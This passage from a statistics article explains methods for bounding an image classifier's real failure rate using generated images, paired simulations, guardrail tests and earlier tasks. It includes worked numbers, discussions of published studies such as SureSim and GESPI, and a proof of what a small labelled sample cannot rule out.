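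Suppose the tester labels n real images and makes a generated counterpart of each. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the classifier fails on real image i, and let Gᵢ be 1 if it fails on the counterpart. The tester also makes counterparts of N further real images, and Hⱼ is 1 if the classifier fails on the jth of these. For any fixed number λ, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σⱼ Hⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ]

The same process produced both sets of counterparts, so the two averages in the bracket have the same expected value. The bracket therefore has expected value zero, and the estimate has expected value P(F), even if the counterparts look nothing like photographs. But if the N extra images are generated from ordinary prompts instead of new real images, the bracket's expected value is the mismatch between the two kinds of generated image, and the estimate is biased by λ times that mismatch.

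The bracket helps because it cancels some of the chance variation in the real sample. If the labelled images happen to be unusually hard, their counterparts will probably be hard too, and the bracket will lower the estimate. Let σ_Y and σ_G be the standard deviations of Y and G, and let ρ be their correlation within pairs. When N is very large, the variance is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_G + λ²σ_G²) / n

This is smallest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_G, where it equals

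(1 − ρ²) × σ_Y² / n

The failure rate estimated from the n real images alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, and adding generated images can at best multiply that variance by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, so 500 labelled images give the same precision as about 667 would alone. With ρ = 0.9, it falls by 81%, and the equivalent number is about 2,630. Choosing λ well matters most when the correlation is modest. If the two standard deviations are equal and the tester sets λ to 1, the factor is 2(1 − ρ), so the variance does not fall at ρ = 0.5.

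Here ρ is the correlation between a single classifier's failures on real images and its failures on their generated counterparts, unlike the earlier correlations, which were across classifiers. When failures are rare and equally common on real and generated images, ρ is roughly the share of real failures whose counterparts also fail. A correlation of 0.9 then means that the classifier also fails on the counterparts of about nine out of ten real images it gets wrong. If the classifier fails on 0.2% of real images and 1% of counterparts, ρ cannot exceed 0.45, because most of the failing counterparts must belong to real images that the classifier gets right.

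Byun and colleagues show that uninformative synthetic data do no harm when samples are very large, because the best weights then give them no influence. In small samples with rare failures, however, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong. Suppose the classifier labels both members of all 500 pairs correctly and fails on 20 of 10,000 further generated counterparts. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.2%. Y − G is zero in every pair, so its estimated variance is also zero, and the approximate 95% upper limit is only 0.27%. But 500 real images without a failure cannot rule out a real failure rate of 0.6%. If both failure rates are 0.2% and ρ is 0.5, about one test in five will have no failures in any pair.

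### A paired test of robots

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with an interval that is valid for any number of pairs. Its method, SureSim, estimates how well a robot policy (a program that controls a robot) performs in the real world. SureSim uses a physics simulator instead of an image generator, but the statistics are the same.

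The robot had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They ran the same task on the real robot and in the simulator. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

The first policy learned from 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato and was tested on other objects. The paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval averaged 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real results alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get the narrower interval without simulation.

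The formula 1 − ρ² implies a maximum saving of 52% at this correlation. SureSim probably falls short of that partly because it fixes λ at 1 and because a guarantee for small samples needs a wider interval than the variance alone implies. The second policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0, had a correlation of 0.59 when objects started from any of four positions. SureSim then saved over 20% of the real trials, against a theoretical maximum of 35%.

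When Badithela and colleagues dropped one of those four positions, which was hard for the robot both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation showed that this position was harder than the rest, but did not predict which attempts from the three easier positions would fail. The same problem may arise with a good image classifier, since a generator might reproduce the difference between clear and foggy scenes but not the particular clear scenes on which the classifier fails.

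In a check that reused the simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations, the interval had stopped narrowing by the 5,000th, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. Better pairs would have helped more than extra simulations. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both members of a pair and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting points. A tester of image classifiers could likewise generate several counterparts of each photograph and average the results.

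The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the paired ones, but in these experiments the extra ones came from a separate collection of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed objects with no equivalent among the real ones, and explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the interval is centered in the wrong place. People testing image classifiers can avoid this problem more easily, because unlabelled photographs from the right source are often plentiful.

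They also tried an alternative method that estimates the variance from the pairs and assumes the estimate is correct. They used one simulator setting in place of reality, so they knew the true average. This method's intervals could contain the true average less often as the number of simulations grew. The example with 500 perfect pairs would produce the same kind of error.

### Guardrails

Pairing requires a way to turn a real image into a generated one. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (GESPI), by Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), works with any generated images, and limits the harm they can do instead of correcting them. Suppose a tester wants to claim that the real failure rate is below 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of making this claim wrongly. GESPI runs three tests of the claim:

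1. A test on the real images alone, with a 5% error rate.
2. A test on the real and generated images together, also at 5%.
3. A test on the real images alone at a looser level, such as 7%.

The tester makes the claim if the real images support it at the 5% significance level, or if they support it at the 7% level and the pooled images support it at the 5% level. Either way, the real images must support the claim at the 7% level, so the risk of a false claim is at most 7%, however misleading the generated images are.

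The gain is limited for the same reason. If no failures occur, a test at the 5% level needs 299 real images to support a failure rate below 1%, and a test at the 7% level needs 265. Even a perfect generator could therefore save only 34 real images, and a tester who accepted a 7% risk could save the same number without a generator. A good generator does lower the actual risk, which can be close to 5%.

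For a simpler version that uses only the pooled test and the looser real test, Bashari and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

α + min{ε, c × d}

Here α is the intended risk (5%), ε is the extra allowance (2%), and c is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss counts false claims. The distance d is the total variation distance between the distribution of the pooled test's losses on the actual mixture of real and generated data and the distribution of its losses if all the data came from the generator. Because d compares losses instead of images, two generators can produce very different images and still have the same d, if the test makes false claims equally often. The tester does not know d, so can only guarantee in advance that the risk is at most α + ε.

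### Prediction sets for generated ImageNet images

Most of the evidence on images concerns prediction sets, which are lists of labels, such as "husky or wolf", that should contain the correct label with a stated probability. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) built such sets for 30 ImageNet classes with a target probability of 95%, using 15 real images and 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion. The standard method needs at least 19 real images for this target, so with 15 it has to list all 30 labels every time.

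The new method scores how badly each possible label fits an image and uses the generated images to set a cutoff for the scores it allows. The real images limit how far this cutoff can move. With 15 real images and the experiment's settings, the worst-case formula gives 15/16, so the sets of allowed labels contain the correct label at least about 94% of the time, whatever the generator produces. A tester could get the same guarantee from the 15 real images alone by allowing any label that fits no worse than the worst-fitting correct label among them. As with GESPI, the guarantee comes from the real images, at a slightly looser level.

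In practice, the sets were smaller than the full list of labels and contained the correct label about as often as the theory predicts. Sets based only on generated images contained the correct label too rarely for some classes. In the later GESPI experiments, which used FLUX images, such sets contained the correct label for only 60% of real photographs of Siberian huskies, although Bashari and colleagues thought the generated huskies looked good.

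These guarantees do not bound the classifier's failure rate, P(F), which depends on how often its single answer is wrong. Even with a poor classifier, prediction sets can contain the correct label 95% of the time by listing more labels. The 94% is also an average over possible sets of 15 calibration images, so the probability may be lower for a particular set.

### Learning the gap from earlier tests

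A tester with no real images for the current task may have some from earlier tasks. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses earlier tasks to learn how far synthetic results tend to be from real ones. For example, each task might be testing a scan classifier at a different hospital. The tester would measure the gap P(F) − Q(F) at each earlier hospital and use these gaps to correct the generated failure rate at a new one.

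This requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the tasks along with their datasets, including the real dataset the tester would have collected for the current task, would not change their joint distribution. With 39 earlier tasks, the current task's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 40, so the probability that it is the largest is at most 1/40, or 2.5%.

The tester doesn't know the earlier gaps exactly, so they have to calculate an upper limit for each. Suppose these limits have a 1.5% chance of error, and the largest is 0.3 percentage points. For 20 failures in 10,000 generated images, the upper limit on Q(F) is 0.33%, with a 1% chance of error. Adding 0.3 points to this gives a limit of 0.63% on the real failure rate, and the three chances of error add up to 5%.

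The method still needs real images, but they come from the earlier tasks. A hospital with 500 labelled scans cannot show that its own gap is below 0.3 points, because even if the classifier fails on none of them, that result is consistent with a real failure rate above 0.8% at this error level. To obtain the limit in the example, most of the 39 hospitals would each need well over a thousand labelled scans.

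Tan and Zrnic tested the method on surveys and on ratings of AI models. In one test, GPT-3.5 imitated American voters who rated political and social groups from 0 to 100. Tan and Zrnic learned the gaps from 33 averages in the 2016 survey and applied them to 33 averages in the 2020 survey. The corrected intervals contained the real average in 97% of cases, against a target of 85%, but their median width was 29.8 points. Intervals computed as if the imitated answers were real contained the real average in 3% of cases. For the ratings of AI models, an automated judge imitated human preferences. The corrected intervals contained the human result for all 73 models, while the uncorrected intervals contained it for 19% of them.

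Tan and Zrnic prove that if the tasks are not exchangeable, the confidence level falls by at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each is the distance between the joint distributions of the gap limits before and after swapping the current task with an earlier one. Giving more weight to similar tasks reduces the loss of confidence, but nobody can calculate that loss without knowing how the current gap behaves. In the *GenSyn10* experiments, for example, further training on generated images turned an overestimate of the failure rate into an underestimate for all five networks in the earlier table. Nobody could have predicted this from the original classifiers' gaps.

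A tester with some real images for the current task can calculate one limit on the failure rate from them and another from earlier tasks, allow a 2.5% chance of error for each, and use the lower limit. Tan and Zrnic point out that this can tighten the limit far more than GESPI can, because GESPI's limit is at best as strong as the one calculated from the real images alone at the looser error level. The larger gain depends on the tasks being exchangeable.

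### Methods that still rely on the generator

Some methods use real images but still assume that the generator is accurate. 3S testing, proposed by van Breugel and colleagues, trains the generator on the real test set but does not use that set to correct the failure rate measured on the generator's output. Comparing results from several trained generators would reveal some errors, but not those that all the generators share.

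OSYN, a method by Hoang Thanh and colleagues, gives a formal lower bound on the real error, but a safety claim requires an upper bound. A classifier known to fail on at least 0.1% of real images could still fail on half of them.

OSYN divides the possible examples into regions, with one real example at the center of each, and then searches for generated examples that make the lower bound as high as possible. The main part of the bound is

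(average loss on the generated examples) − (average loss difference between real and generated examples in the same region) − B

where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and B allows for chance in the real sample. The theorem requires the number of generated examples in each region to follow the real frequencies of the regions. Since these are unknown, OSYN uses the generator's frequencies, which is the assumption that a test of the generator was supposed to avoid.

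The generated examples also do not improve the lower bound. For a generated example with loss u and a real one with loss s, u − |u − s| is at most s. The first two terms together therefore cannot exceed a weighted average of the losses on the real examples, whichever generated examples OSYN selects. If the classifier labels all the real examples correctly, the lower bound is useless.

B is large even when there are some failures. With 500 regions of equal weight and a 5% error, B is about 5.5 percentage points, so the theorem can't give a positive lower bound for a classifier that fails on fewer than about 5.5% of the real examples. Hoang Thanh and colleagues report that OSYN estimates error more accurately than rival methods on simulated and tabular data, but they did not test it on images.

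### What n real images cannot rule out

If a classifier makes no mistakes on n labelled real images, the exact 95% upper limit on its real failure rate is about 3/n. No method can reliably use generated images to get a much lower limit without assuming something about the generator, because the classifier might fail only on a small part of the real distribution that the labelled images happened to miss.

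Suppose the classifier never fails on real images. Divide the real images into a huge number of tiny, equally probable groups, and choose a share ε of the groups at random. Change the correct labels in the chosen groups so that the classifier fails on every image in them. Its real failure rate rises from zero to ε, while the images, the classifier and the generator stay the same.

Each labelled image avoids the chosen groups with probability 1 − ε, so all n avoid them with probability (1 − ε)^n. The tester then has exactly the same data as before the change, including any number of generated images and unlabelled real ones. Let b be the probability that the method reports a limit below ε when the classifier never fails. After the change, it still reports such a limit with probability at least b × (1 − ε)^n, averaged over the choice of groups, and every such limit is too low. A valid 95% limit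 is too low at most 5% of the time, so

b ≤ 0.05 / (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 1/n, the probability (1 − ε)^n is about 37%, so b is at most about 14%. With 500 labelled real images, a valid method can therefore report a limit below 0.2% at most 14% of the time, and one below 0.02% at most 5.5% of the time, even for a perfect classifier. These maximum probabilities cannot be zero, because a method could ignore the data, report a limit of zero in a random 5% of tests and 100% in the rest, and still be valid.

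The same reasoning applies to paired images. When none of the real images produces a failure, the pairs contain no evidence about whether the generator reproduces real failures. A correlation of 0.9 makes 500 labelled images as informative as about 2,630 for estimating an average, but the tester would have to assume that the generator reproduces real failures to justify a limit of 3/2,630, or 0.11%.

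Lowering the limit therefore requires an assumption that rules out some of these hidden failures. The table shows the limit under various assumptions when a tester has 500 labelled real images and 10,000 generated ones, and the classifier fails on none of them. Each limit has 95% confidence if its assumption is true.

| Added assumption | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60% |
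| The density ratio is at most 5 | 0.15% |
| The task is exchangeable with 39 earlier ones, whose gaps have upper limits of at most 0.1 points | 0.15% |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.001 | 0.13% |
| At least half of real failures have a generated counterpart that also fails | 0.06% |
| The classifier fails only on the 10% of real images where it is least confident | 0.06% |
| The real failure rate is no higher than the generator failure rate | 0.03% |

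The assumption about counterparts requires the 10,000 generated images to be counterparts of new real images. If the classifier also fails on the counterparts of at least half of the real images it fails on, then it fails on counterparts at least half as often as on real images, so its real failure rate is at most twice 0.03%, or 0.06%. The assumption would be false if most real failures were on snowy signs and the generator left out the snow.

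The tester can use the assumption about confidence without a generator, by finding the 10% of unlabelled real images on which the classifier is least confident and drawing all 500 images to label from that group. If the classifier gets all 500 right, its failure rate within the group is at most 0.6%, and under the assumption its failures make up at most 0.06% of all images. A classifier that confidently misreads snow-covered signs would break this assumption too.

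Testing on the 500 real images can reveal a serious error in these assumptions but will often miss a smaller one. If the real failure rate were 0.3%, ten times the limit in the last row, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no failures in all 500 images. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,000 labelled real images.
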